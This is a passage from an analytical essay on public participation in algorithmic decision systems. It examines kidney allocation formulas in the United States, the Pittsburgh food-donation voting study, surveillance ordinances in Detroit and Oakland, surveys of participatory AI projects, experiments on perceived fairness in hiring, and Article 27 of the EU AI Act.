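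In San Francisco, for example, families ranked public schools and an algorithm assigned places largely according to those rankings. The school district wanted more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system. Families without a car could not realistically choose a school across the city without a school bus. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which families could not request by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

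Robertson and Salehi support collecting preferences in some cases. They cite the food project as an example of how it can build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources. They also recommend letting people vote on the factors behind a decision, as the participants in Pittsburgh did. This favourable view fits the participants better than it fits the clients, who had much less power than anyone in the study.

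In the Pittsburgh method's defense, its participants did more than choose from a list. Earlier interviews had supplied the features, and participants wrote their own rules, set the voting weights and discussed their objections with the researchers. But the researchers had designed the process, and some participants could not think of an alternative to the Borda rule. One gave only a weak form of consent, accepting the rule because he didn't know how else it could work.

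The strongest defence of making participants choose between two pantries is that somebody has to choose. A load of bread will go stale if nobody sends it anywhere, so a participant who rejects both pantries leaves the decision to a busy dispatcher working from memory. Voting between imperfect options is better than that, and it doesn't stop anyone from campaigning for better ones. This defence doesn't apply to systems that an institution could decide not to build. Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted the city to stop scoring welfare applicants, and its members could not have expressed that by choosing which of two applicants the city should investigate. A "neither" button would record such an objection, but the institution would still have to decide beforehand what to do if most people pressed it.

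## Allocating donor kidneys in the United States

Pantry clients in Pittsburgh had no vote on the rule for allocating food, but American kidney patients spent years arguing with doctors and officials about the rule for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, writes this rule under the oversight of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). When a kidney becomes available, a computer uses the rule to rank the candidates. About 115,000 people were hoping for a kidney in 2020, according to *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an article from the Stanford University institute HAI.

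The rule is a published formula, not a model that learns from labels. It belongs here because the people who wrote it had to settle the same questions as the designers of a learned model, such as what to predict and whose losses to count, and because patients bear the results. Since the formula is published, a patient can object to a particular term in it, which a job applicant can't do with an employer's ranking software. One part of the formula, an estimate of how long a person will live after a transplant, comes from past records. This estimate has a selective labels problem, because only people who received a kidney could supply the data.

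The Russell Sage Foundation's summary of *Voices in the Code*, a book by the scholar David G. Robinson, describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked out a new kidney allocation formula between 2004 and 2014. The formula took effect on 4 December 2014, after more than a decade of debate and planning, according to Data & Society, a research institute that hosted a talk by Robinson.

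### Ranking patients by years of life gained

In 2000 the federal government issued the Final Rule, which requires the network to balance efficient use of organs against fair access to them. According to *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*, the rule prompted a review of the kidney formula, with calls to gain more years of life from the available kidneys and to reduce disparities in access. The existing formula relied heavily on waiting time, so a kidney that could have worked for decades might go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young person might receive a poor one and soon need another.

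The network's kidney committee proposed giving weight to *life years from transplant* (LYFT), the number of years a transplant would probably add to a person's life. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 more years with a transplant and 15 without, a gain of 20 years. A 68-year-old would live 12 more years with one and 5 without, a gain of 7. The transplant would more than double the remaining life of both patients, with a slightly larger proportional gain for the older one, but LYFT would strongly favor the younger one.

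The network presented the idea at a public forum in Dallas in 2007 and held another in St. Louis in 2009. Older patients and their advocates objected that LYFT would in practice rank people largely by age, and that newcomers would overtake people who had waited for years. Other critics doubted that the estimates were accurate enough for individuals, or that patients would understand the formula.

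Supporters of LYFT made the serious counterargument that every kidney given to someone with less to gain deprives someone else of years of life. Waiting time is not a neutral criterion either, since it favours people who can survive a long wait. Dialysis allows the network to consider more than who will die first. The ethicist Robert Veatch explained on The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2011), a radio programme, that dialysis can keep a patient alive for years, though people with transplants generally do better. But patients' interests in the network's choice conflict, and a 30-year-old on the list had good reason to want LYFT.

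### From the proposal to the rule

The network gave up LYFT and in 2011 proposed a simpler plan. The best 20% of kidneys would go first to the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival. For the other 80%, candidates within 15 years of the donor's age would come first. Federal civil rights officials then warned that this age matching would conflict with the Age Discrimination Act, and the network dropped it. The final rule kept only the survival matching for the best 20% of kidneys.

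| | Earlier proposal or practice | Rule of 2014 | Most likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life | LYFT would affect the ranking for kidneys in general | Expected survival gives priority only for the best 20% of kidneys | Public objections, and possibly legal risk |
| Age matching | Priority within 15 years of the donor's age for 80% of kidneys | None | Federal law |
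| Waiting time | Starts when a hospital puts the patient on the list | Starts with dialysis, if that came first | Professionals' concern about late referrals |
| Patients who are hard to match | Extra points only above a high cut-off | Points that rise steeply with difficulty | Medical committees |

Consultation deserves most credit for the first change. In OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), a collection of public comments, one person complains that a new plan resembles LYFT, which the community had "previously rejected". However, LYFT relied so heavily on age that it might have run into the same law as age matching, so officials could have stopped it without any complaints from patients.

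The new rule counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them. Someone who began dialysis in 2010 and joined the list in 2014 would have started with four years of waiting time instead of none. Unequal access to the list was a well-documented medical problem, and counting from dialysis had been discussed alongside LYFT, so we can't attribute this change to the protests against LYFT.

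### What happened after 2014

The clearest gains went to *highly sensitised* patients, whose antibodies would attack the kidneys of most donors. Under the new rule, patients incompatible with 99% of donors get priority across a region, and those incompatible with virtually all donors get it nationwide. The *Canadian Highly Sensitized Patient Program Report*, which reviews the American results, puts the transplant rate for highly sensitised patients at 2.4% before the change and 13.4% in the first year after it. Their median wait fell from more than 19 years to 3.2 years.

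Kidneys had to travel farther to reach these patients. Among shipped kidneys, the share that spent more than 24 hours in cold storage rose from 21.4% to 29.2%. Long storage makes a kidney more likely to be slow to start working, although six-month survival of the transplanted kidneys did not change.

The evidence by age is less favourable. Early monitoring found that transplants shifted from people over 50 towards younger adults, even without LYFT. *Burden of excess mortality* also raises the possibility that middle-aged recipients suffered a disproportionate share of additional deaths after the change. However, the rule gave more priority to highly sensitised patients and those who had spent a long time on dialysis before joining the list. Both groups face higher medical risks, so more deaths among recipients would not prove that the rule had made any given patient worse off.

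*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, a medical review, cites short-term studies in which transplant rates rose for Black and other minority patients. *Waiting-List and early posttransplant prognosis among ethnoracial groups* found that yearly deaths on the waiting list fell among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients after December 2014. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the number of deaths also depends on the supply of kidneys and the size of the waiting list.

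The formula counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which compensates patients for a late referral but does not help those who never reach the list. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* followed 439,455 Black and white adults who began dialysis between 2015 and 2019. Over a median of one year, hospitals listed 20.7% of the white patients and 20.5% of the Black patients. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, however, Black patients were 14% less likely to be listed.

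These are all effects of the formula, and highly sensitised patients would have gained just as much if a committee had written it in private. The effect of consultation is the difference between this formula and the one the network would otherwise have adopted. If that was LYFT, consultation probably spared older candidates larger losses but lost younger ones some years of life. A simulation could estimate both amounts, but it couldn't show whether the government would have allowed LYFT.

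### Comparing criteria in pairs

The 2014 rule sorts candidates into classes, and nobody in a lower class can outrank anyone in a higher one, however long they have waited. In 2018 the network began planning *continuous distribution*, which would replace such classes with a single score for each candidate. The plan covered all organs. For kidneys, the score would be a weighted sum of the candidate's ratings on several criteria, with each rating usually between 0 and 1.

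To get advice on the weights, the network opened an online exercise to patients, professionals and the public from January to March 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results. Participants compared eight criteria two at a time, with 28 pairs in all. Each criterion appeared as a type of patient, such as "a very nearby candidate", and participants had to assume the two patients were otherwise identical. They chose one and rated its importance relative to the other from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme).

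The *Analytic Hierarchy Process* turns these ratings into weights. Suppose someone rates urgency as 2 times as important as difficulty of matching and 6 times as important as nearness, and difficulty of matching as 3 times as important as nearness. These answers are consistent, since 2 × 3 = 6, and they give weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. Real answers are seldom so consistent. A common way to calculate the weights is to put the ratings in a table and take the geometric mean of each row. In this example, the rows are 1, 2 and 6 for urgency, ½, 1 and 3 for difficulty, and ⅙, ⅓ and 1 for nearness. Their means are about 2.29, 1.14 and 0.38, and dividing each by their total gives the same weights. In Pittsburgh each participant's model voted on every donation, but this method produces one set of weights for everybody.

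Opposite opinions cancel out here too, since ratings of 4 and ¼ have a geometric mean of 1, or "equal". Larkin reports that because opinions varied within groups, many comparisons showed only a moderate preference or none.

### Who took part and what they preferred

Of the 431 participants, 65% were transplant hospital professionals and 10%, or about 43 people, were patients or patients' relatives. Most of this second group had already received a kidney or were related to someone who had, so at most about 20 of them could still have been waiting for a kidney. Some of the professionals may also have been patients.

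Larkin acknowledges that the overall results lean towards the views of hospital professionals, and gives another version in which six groups count equally. Equal weighting raises the patients' share of influence from 10% to about 17%. But it also gives about 17% to the "general public/other" group, which made up 1% of participants, so about four people count as much as about 280 hospital professionals.

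Overall, participants ranked medical urgency (running out of ways to receive dialysis) first and nearness to the donor last. They were split on whether to prioritize children or people who had once donated an organ. In seven comparisons involving a patient who had waited 10 to 15 years, they favored the other patient five times, including when that patient had excellent expected survival. They favored the long wait only over nearness and over needing a kidney after a liver transplant.

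The network's documents differ on how much the groups disagreed. In April 2022, Larkin stressed the "variability" in weights between groups. In August, *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) described "general consistency" in the results of the same exercise. The second description fits best at the extremes, since all groups gave high weight to urgency, children and previous donors. It may be less true of the criteria in between.

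Some participants' comments show why a committee might hesitate to follow the results directly. One hard-to-match patient argued that such patients should come first and wrote, "I should know as I am one". A living donor argued for keeping the priority promised to donors. Both had relevant knowledge and a personal stake. Several people also rejected a fixed weight for nearness, because a lower-quality kidney tolerates a long journey badly while a good one may travel well. The economist Alvin Roth had raised a related worry in a 2021 blog post, *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system*, where he wrote that the method cannot integrate the different aspects people are evaluating.

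### How the committees used the weights

Larkin and White explain that the kidney and pancreas committees used the weights as a nonbinding baseline for choosing which versions of the score to simulate. The committees also considered public comments, their own priorities and the law. A separate focus group of patients and living donors discussed some of the results. The group supported giving previous donors significant priority, and some members said that long periods on dialysis make patients sicker and harder to treat.

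The kidney committee then decided not to cap waiting-time points, a choice the network's ethics committee and public comments had favoured. Under the draft scale, a patient gets the full weight for waiting time after ten years and additional points after that. This partly made up for how poorly waiting time had scored in the pairwise exercise.

The participants compared criteria, but the committees chose the rating scales, which can matter just as much. For highly sensitised patients, the first simulations used an exponential curve with a base of 100,000, where the lung formula had used 100. If such a curve runs from 0 to 1, a patient who is incompatible with 90% of donors gets a rating of about 0.63 with a base of 100 and 0.32 with a base of 100,000. With a weight of 20 points, the patient would get roughly 13 points on the first curve and 6 on the second. The committees sensibly wanted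 to separate the hardest cases from the rest, but participants who voted for "an extremely difficult to match candidate" had no say in how quickly the points drop for patients who are less difficult to match.

The scale for expected survival reopened part of the argument about LYFT. Let E be a candidate's position in the ranking by expected survival, from 0 (longest) to 1 (shortest), and K the kidney's position by quality, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The draft rating was

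0.5 + 2(E − 0.5)(K − 0.5).

| | K = 0.1 | K = 0.3 | K = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.1 (long expected survival) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| E = 0.9 (short expected survival) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

The 2014 rule gives candidates with long expected survival no priority for a kidney with K = 0.3, because the kidney is outside the best 20%. The draft score would favour the candidate who is likely to live longer. Older candidates would get more points than before for the worst kidneys and fewer for many good ones. Public comments on the idea were mixed, but the kidney committee thought the scale reflected outcomes more accurately and chose it for that reason. The scale resembles LYFT, as the 2025 commenter suggested, but LYFT measured the gain from a transplant, while this scale considers only survival after it.

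Committees later relied heavily on simulation to choose weights. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated 50,000 possible policies, built a website where committee members could explore the results, and highlighted four policies that balanced the objectives differently. This is arguably a better way to choose than asking people to compare two imaginary patients, because it shows how a set of weights would affect actual groups of patients. But the committees still chose among the results. According to OPTN (2025), every committee has at least two members who represent patients, donors or caregivers.

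### Why the new score is on hold

In July 2025 HRSA told the network to pause all new work on continuous distribution (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). It was concerned about *allocation out of sequence*, in which the local organisation handling a donated organ skips people at the top of the ranking and offers the organ to someone lower down. HRSA told the network's patient committee that kidney allocation had followed the rules about 95% of the time until the network replaced regional boundaries with 250-mile circles around the donor hospital. Compliance then fell to between 75% and 80% (OPTN, 2025). Compliance in lung allocation also fell after continuous distribution began there in 2023.

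Local organisations say they skip people on the waiting list to place a difficult kidney before it spoils. HRSA replies that the share of unused organs has risen along with the skipping, so skipping doesn't seem to prevent waste. But an increase in hard-to-place kidneys would raise both figures, which weakens this evidence. The organisations that skip most often do handle more low-quality kidneys.

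Whatever the reason, patients can lose at this stage what they gained in the debate over the formula. If the operator bypasses the ranking, the candidate with the highest score may not get the offer and may not find out. HRSA's demands in 2025 included a public tool to show how often patients are passed over in this way.

One member of the patient committee passed on fears that the pause would prevent some people from getting a match, while another supported dealing with the skipping first. The committee asked when work would resume, but HRSA could not give a date. In *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, a memo to the network's board, Lynch (2025) attributes the pause mainly to limited money and more urgent safety work. Before resuming, the network must submit a plan to correct the problem in lung allocation and another to monitor the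 next organ allocated using such a score, such as the heart.

The network has made some progress on the first condition. In June 2026 it was seeking public comment on changes to the lung score (HRSA, 2026). According to the agenda for the board's August meeting (OPTN, 2026), members were still preparing a policy on organ offers for public comment in September. HRSA's update that month did not mention continuous distribution for kidneys, so the pause appears to have continued. The 2014 rule, with the circles added later, still determines the ranking.

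## When participation changes a system and when it does not

The table compares the six cases, with Pennsylvania's sentencing tool representing the courts.

| Case | Feedback providers | Affected people | What they asked for | What changed | Who decided | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in Amsterdam | City investigators | Welfare applicants | Stop the project; drop variables such as year of birth | The city dropped variables, and stopped after the pilot | Alderman and city council | Wrongful flags by group; share of flags worth investigating |
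| Child protection in Allegheny County | Agency staff and judges, through past removals; call screeners | Parents and children | In researchers' workshops: money and help for families, a say over policy, for some no scoring | Nothing traceable to parents | The county | Investigations, removals, racial gaps; in Colorado, injuries |
| Hiring | Recruiters and interviewers | Job applicants | A chance to see and appeal results; in court, a remedy for alleged discrimination | Nothing so far | Employers | Estimated interview success and diversity |
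| Sentencing in Pennsylvania | Police and courts, through their records | Defendants and victims | No tool; no reliance on arrests; no points for gender | The label now requires a conviction; judges no longer see a risk category | Sentencing commission, under a legislative mandate | How often judges used the tool and ordered reports |
| Donated food in Pittsburgh | Charity staff, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations | Recipient organisations and their clients | From clients, in earlier interviews: priority for greater need | A rule that favoured poorer areas, perhaps never used | The charity's dispatchers | Simulated distribution of past donations |
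| Donor kidneys | Hospitals, through transplant records; committees; public commenters | Kidney patients | From older patients: no ranking by years of life gained | Expected survival gives priority only for the best 20% of kidneys | The transplant network, under federal oversight | Transplants and deaths before and after |

Affected people did not make the final decision in any of these cases, and no one measured the effect of participation itself. The cases are more useful for seeing which requests institutions granted.

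### Requests to adjust and requests to stop

Institutions seem to grant requests to adjust a system more often than requests not to build it. In these cases, affected people or their advocates made four clear requests for adjustment. They asked Amsterdam to drop certain variables, Pennsylvania to stop relying on arrests and to stop scoring gender, and the kidney network to give less weight to expected survival. The institutions granted all but the request about gender. People also asked Amsterdam and Pennsylvania to have no system at all, and neither request succeeded at the time.

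This evidence is thin, because if three of the six requests had succeeded at random, there would have been a one in five chance that all three were adjustments. The count also depends on how the kidney dispute is classified. It was arguably an adjustment, because the older patients still wanted some formula to allocate the kidneys. But they also wanted the network to abandon a whole method of ranking, and it did, which could count as a successful refusal. In that case, two of three adjustments and one of three refusals would have succeeded. The parents' demands aren't evidence either way, because they made them to researchers, not to Allegheny County.

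If the pattern is real, one likely cause is that removing a variable takes little effort and leaves the institution's aims intact. The body that hears an objection may also lack the power to do what the objectors ask. Pennsylvania's commission, for example, could not repeal the law that ordered it to build a tool.

Some requests to stop may also be mistaken. The Colorado trial suggests that refusing a scoring tool can leave children less safe, so a low success rate for refusals doesn't prove that institutions treat people unfairly. Whether institutions responded to the reasons people gave would be better evidence.

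An adjustment can also come close to a refusal. In Pennsylvania, critics won changes that resulted in a tool most judges seem to ignore.

### Detroit and Oakland

A request to stop using a system failed in Detroit, which Pandey and Saxena compare with Oakland, California. In 2017 the city's police began adding facial recognition to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. They had signed the contract without public input or the city council's approval. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights organisations was fighting the contract at council hearings. Tawana Petty, a local organiser, told the council that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate said that crime victims wanted the police to have every possible tool. The council voted to extend the contract.

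The organisers did win an ordinance in 2021 that requires the city to hold a public hearing and the council to vote before the police deploy a new surveillance technology. But the ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define and the council approves in closed session. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope".

Oakland's law requires review earlier in the process. After residents organised against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. Under a later ordinance, this citizen commission must review a surveillance technology before the council can approve it. The council must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

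This is *binding participation* only in the weaker sense, because the council must consider the commission's recommendation but may reject it. The commission's nine volunteers are also not necessarily the people the police watch most.

Oakland has not always followed its own rules. In 2021 the advocacy group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission's volunteers had no full-time staff to follow up on the requests. A duty to consult is much less useful if the reviewers can't find out what they are reviewing. Pandey and Saxena note that Oakland's ordinance also has an emergency exception.

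Oakland's commission still had an advantage over Detroit's protesters that had little to do with how well anyone argued. Detroit's protesters wanted to take away a tool that the police had been using for three years, whereas Oakland's police have to make the case for a new technology and don't buy it if the answer is no. Amsterdam's Participation Council would have been in a stronger position under such a rule, because the city would have had to complete a review and justify the model's benefits before starting its pilot.

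### Whether official records filter out refusals

Pandey and Saxena explain more generally why participation changes so little, describing what they call the *legibility trap*. An institution can account only for what it has recorded, and it decides in advance what to record, such as attendance, categories of feedback and compliance reports. Objections that a system should not exist, or that it continues a long history of mistreatment, do not fit these categories. The official account therefore omits the objections that would constrain the institution most, and the institution can still truthfully say that it consulted people.

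They base this on a close reading of their 22 documents from Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. For each document, they noted whether affected people appear in it, in what words, and what those people had said elsewhere that it omits. Allegheny County's account of its six meetings, for example, does not include what anyone said.

In other cases, a lack of power explains the outcome better than a lack of records. Amsterdam's own research platform discusses the Participation Council's concerns, Pennsylvania's commission heard many witnesses who opposed the whole project, and even Allegheny County described the parents' workshops before rejecting their concerns. In all three, the institution received the objection intact and went ahead.

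Another weakness of the Detroit evidence is that Pandey and Saxena's source for the council hearing is a report by WDET, a local radio station. The council's response to Petty may look thin there because a journalist shortened it.

They also argue that Oakland partly escaped the trap because of four conditions. The law provided for refusal before any particular proposal came up, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the burden of proof lay with the institution, and the police had to report every year. These conditions are sensible, but three cases cannot show that they caused the difference. All four occur together in Oakland, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Strong local organising might also have produced both the ordinance and more cautious officials. The evidence concerns procedure and does not establish that Oakland's residents suffered fewer wrongful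 stops or less surveillance than they otherwise would have.

Pandey and Saxena reply that they chose the cases for their differences, not because they are typical. They say their claim would be refuted by one case in which a well-designed method gave a community real control over a public AI system in use, without any outside legal authority. They found none in the research they reviewed, and none of the six cases qualifies either. Pittsburgh comes closest, but 412 Food Rescue is a charity and its dispatchers could overrule the vote. The kidney network might have had to drop its plan for legal reasons anyway.

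### What participants usually get to decide

The survey by Delgado and colleagues covers 80 papers. In all of them, participants helped shape the user interface, for example by commenting on how the system should explain its outputs. They could influence the model itself, such as its features, objective or threshold, in only eight. Eight projects set out to let participants shape the system's purpose, and none let them rule out AI.

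Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only three projects involved community members from beginning to end. Researchers told Delgado and colleagues that deadlines, funding and managers' targets had forced them to scale back their plans. One researcher who worked on public services said children have a stake but no agency, because the law does not let them make decisions.

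The finding that nobody could rule out AI may partly reflect how Delgado and colleagues chose papers. They searched for papers that describe the design of an AI system, and a team that participants had persuaded to build nothing would probably not have written one. This is a version of the selective labels problem, because successful refusals leave no record. The survey is better evidence about what happens within projects that go ahead.

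Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, assembled an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects from public documents. It records the stages at which people took part, and a project can appear under several:

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Collecting data | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
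| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Training the model | 16 | 12% |
| Developing the model | 9 | 7% |

Most projects in Mushkani's atlas let people help define the problem. This seems to contradict Delgado and colleagues, probably because the two collections include different kinds of projects. Mushkani includes a project only if its documents describe some way for participants to influence decisions, and leaves out those that merely tested a product on users. The largest group, with 39 projects, is community-led, and a community that starts its own project naturally defines the problem. So we can't use the atlas to estimate how often participants have influence in general. In both collections, people rarely take part in building the model, including choosing the labels and features.

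Mushkani also stresses that the atlas is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe. Partner organisations are missing from 36 records. Only 29 records give the year a project ended, partly because 79 projects are still active. Mushkani argues that a useful record should at least name the stage, the participants, the decisions they influenced and how their input led to those decisions. Without the last two, readers cannot tell whether a project changed course in response to participants or only consulted them.

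Affected people are often absent altogether. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), which draws on interviews about public sector algorithms, describes citizens as "structurally absent" from start to finish, and most interviewees did not mention them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine learning projects. The interviewees often found it harder to involve the people a system affects than the people who would use it.

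Employees sometimes stand in for the people they serve. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops on fairness at Kiva, a nonprofit through which people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. All nine participants worked for Kiva. The researchers chose employees because they would decide what to do with the results and understood the trade-offs. Those are good reasons to include employees, but they don't justify leaving borrowers out.

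### Whether having a say makes a decision seem fair

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people are more willing to accept decisions when they have a say. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction*, cite research in which people judged a process fairer if they could speak, even when they spoke too late to change the decision. They also cite experiments in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the adjustment allowed was too small to improve its forecasts much. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that a sense of control may do more than seeing how a model works to reduce people's reluctance to use it.

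These findings help explain why participation appeals to institutions. If people feel better after speaking to someone who has already made the decision, a satisfaction survey cannot show that they had any influence.

Wang and colleagues tested whether applicants want safeguards only because safeguards correct mistakes. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table gives the average effect of each feature on the chance that a job seeker would choose a system:

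| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision, with AI screening or advice | 27.2 |
| A rejected applicant can have a human review the decision | 15.6 |
| An applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent organisation audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

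People valued appeals about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a change of less than 5 points as negligible, and the change for appeals fell within an even stricter limit of 3 points. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them much more at the higher rate. For example, if appeals reversed half of all wrongful rejections, they would correct 5 per 100 qualified applicants at the 10% rate and 15 at the 30% rate.

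One interpretation is that people want a right to appeal partly because it treats them with respect. Participants may also have suspected that a system with so many errors would handle appeals badly, and the experiment can't rule this out. The choices were hypothetical, and appealing took applicants no time or effort. Participants also had to choose one of the two systems, so someone who wanted neither could not say so.

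The experiment gives employers a reason to offer appeals even if their software is accurate. It does not cover having a say in the design, which the public may value less. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports two similar experiments with more than 3,000 people from representative German samples. Participants chose between algorithms for predicting burglaries and, in the second experiment, also between algorithms for predicting skin cancer. They were willing to give up both transparency and stakeholder involvement in the design for small gains in effectiveness.

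Few of these respondents can have been likely targets of predictive policing, and people who choose a system may judge it differently from those it is used on. This limits how far an institution could cite the result as a reason to skip participation. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues asked 114 people to recommend an algorithm for hiring workers to label pictures of dogs. The participants strongly preferred the most accurate one and generally judged it fairer, although it used the income and occupation of a worker's parents.

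Another 1,404 people, the would-be workers, believed that an algorithm had accepted or rejected them, but the researchers had done so at random. The rejected workers could share a $1 bonus with whoever had chosen the algorithm. When they had not seen accuracy figures, fewer of them shared it if the algorithm used their parents' circumstances. When they had seen the figures, they preferred the two more accurate algorithms to the simplest one. The workers were less willing than the choosers to accept accuracy as a sufficient reason for using a feature, but they did not just reject whatever had gone against them.

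*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that people's views on which features are fair to use in bail decisions depended on their politics and on whether they had personal experience of such decisions. A survey of the general public may therefore not show what defendants think.

All of these experiments measure opinions, so they leave open whether participation leads to better decisions. To test that directly, researchers would randomly assign welfare offices to design a model with or without applicants, then compare wrongful flags, missed errors and the burden on applicants.

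### The critics and their opponents

The best-known criticism comes from Sloane and colleagues (2022), who warn of "participation washing". According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argue that current practice often exploits communities. An annotator who labels thousands of examples participates through work but has no influence over the system's purpose. Birhane and colleagues (2022) want the people most affected to be at the centre of development. They also warn, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu, that projects confuse including people with letting them participate, and that companies may co-opt the results.

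According to Pandey and Saxena, Maas and Inglés (2024) argue that participation lacks "teeth" as long as developers decide whom to include, and they call for legal arrangements and different forms of ownership. Better workshops would not solve this problem, because developers could still ignore what participants said.

A researcher in industry told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours, but defended this as better than nothing. That defense is plausible when the designers learn something in those two hours, such as what a variable really stands for, but less plausible when the institution uses the meeting as evidence of consent. Participation also takes people's time and energy. After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted".

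Elmqvist and colleagues give a more ambitious reply from within the Scandinavian tradition. They agree that much participation is superficial and want to return to the tradition's democratic roots. They accept that no community can realistically join in training the largest models, so they focus on systems that people adapt from those models for local use. They also cite a project in which contributors without formal training helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages, so participation need not be small. However, their examples come from schools, creative work, online knowledge, farming and manufacturing, where people largely use the technology themselves, unlike benefit applicants.

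*Are We Asking the Right Questions* (2024) describes research on homelessness services that suggests affected people can discuss technical choices, despite another common objection that these are too difficult for them. The research used comic strips to explain each stage of a system's development, and people without homes helped discuss what problem the system should address, which data it should use and how the model should work.

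People who can't attend may be better represented by someone independent of the institution than by an employee. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) brought municipal ombudsmen and civil society organisations together with city staff to examine a system used by a city. Ombudsmen handle complaints against public bodies, so they should know what tends to go wrong for citizens, but they will still miss people who never complain.

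Pandey and Saxena doubt that legal force is enough, because Oakland had a law and its officials allegedly ignored it. But the commission's problems were missing documents and a lack of staff. A city could fix both by paying for staff and by suspending any technology whose documents the police withhold. Oakland's difficulties therefore support enforcing such laws more than abandoning them.

### A ledger of who changed what

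Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a technical remedy called a *participation ledger*, a database that records which changes developers made in response to people's contributions and links those changes to tests that anyone can repeat later.

In the invented welfare office, applicants might complain that the model treats loans from relatives as undeclared income. The office would record the complaint, the applicants' consent and what it paid them for their time. After correcting the model, it would add a test of 50 made-up applications that contain such loans, and might require the model to flag no more than five for undeclared income. Every later version would have to take the same test. If a new version flagged 20, an authorised representative of the applicants could issue a *capability voucher*, a formal request to pause the model until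 the office had fixed it. Because the test based on their complaint had revealed the fault, the applicants would also earn a *participation credit*, which the office could convert into payment.

The repeatable test is the best part of the idea because consultation usually happens once, while models change often. A later team may undo a correction without knowing why anyone made it. Existing documentation would not prevent this. Mushkani looked at four participatory urban planning projects and found that none fully documented how contributions had led to changes and only one specified how it paid people.

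No working public service has tried the ledger yet. Mushkani has checked only that its data format can hold the necessary records. A voucher works only if the office has agreed to honour it or a contract obliges a supplier to do so. Mushkani acknowledges that institutions might fill in the fields without sharing any power, and that the records could expose people to surveillance. Surveillance is a serious danger for benefit applicants, who may not want the office that pays them to keep a list of their complaints.

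Pandey and Saxena's argument suggests another limit. A request to correct the treatment of loans leads readily to a change and a test, but a request to stop scoring applicants leads to neither if the office refuses. The ledger could still record the request without a change or test, and a long list of such entries would be embarrassing. For the request to have more effect, the office would have to let the applicants' representative use a voucher to block the model before its first use. The ledger would then come close to Oakland's ordinance or go beyond it.

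### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify a supervisory authority.

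Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not oblige the organisations it covers to consult the people affected. The Act's preamble says only that they could involve representatives of those people where appropriate. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed stronger requirements, including six weeks for outside bodies to respond. Amsterdam's three meetings with its Participation Council therefore went further than Article 27 would have required. A private company that ranks job applicants would usually fall outside the article, although the Act classes such ranking as high-risk.

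The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare.

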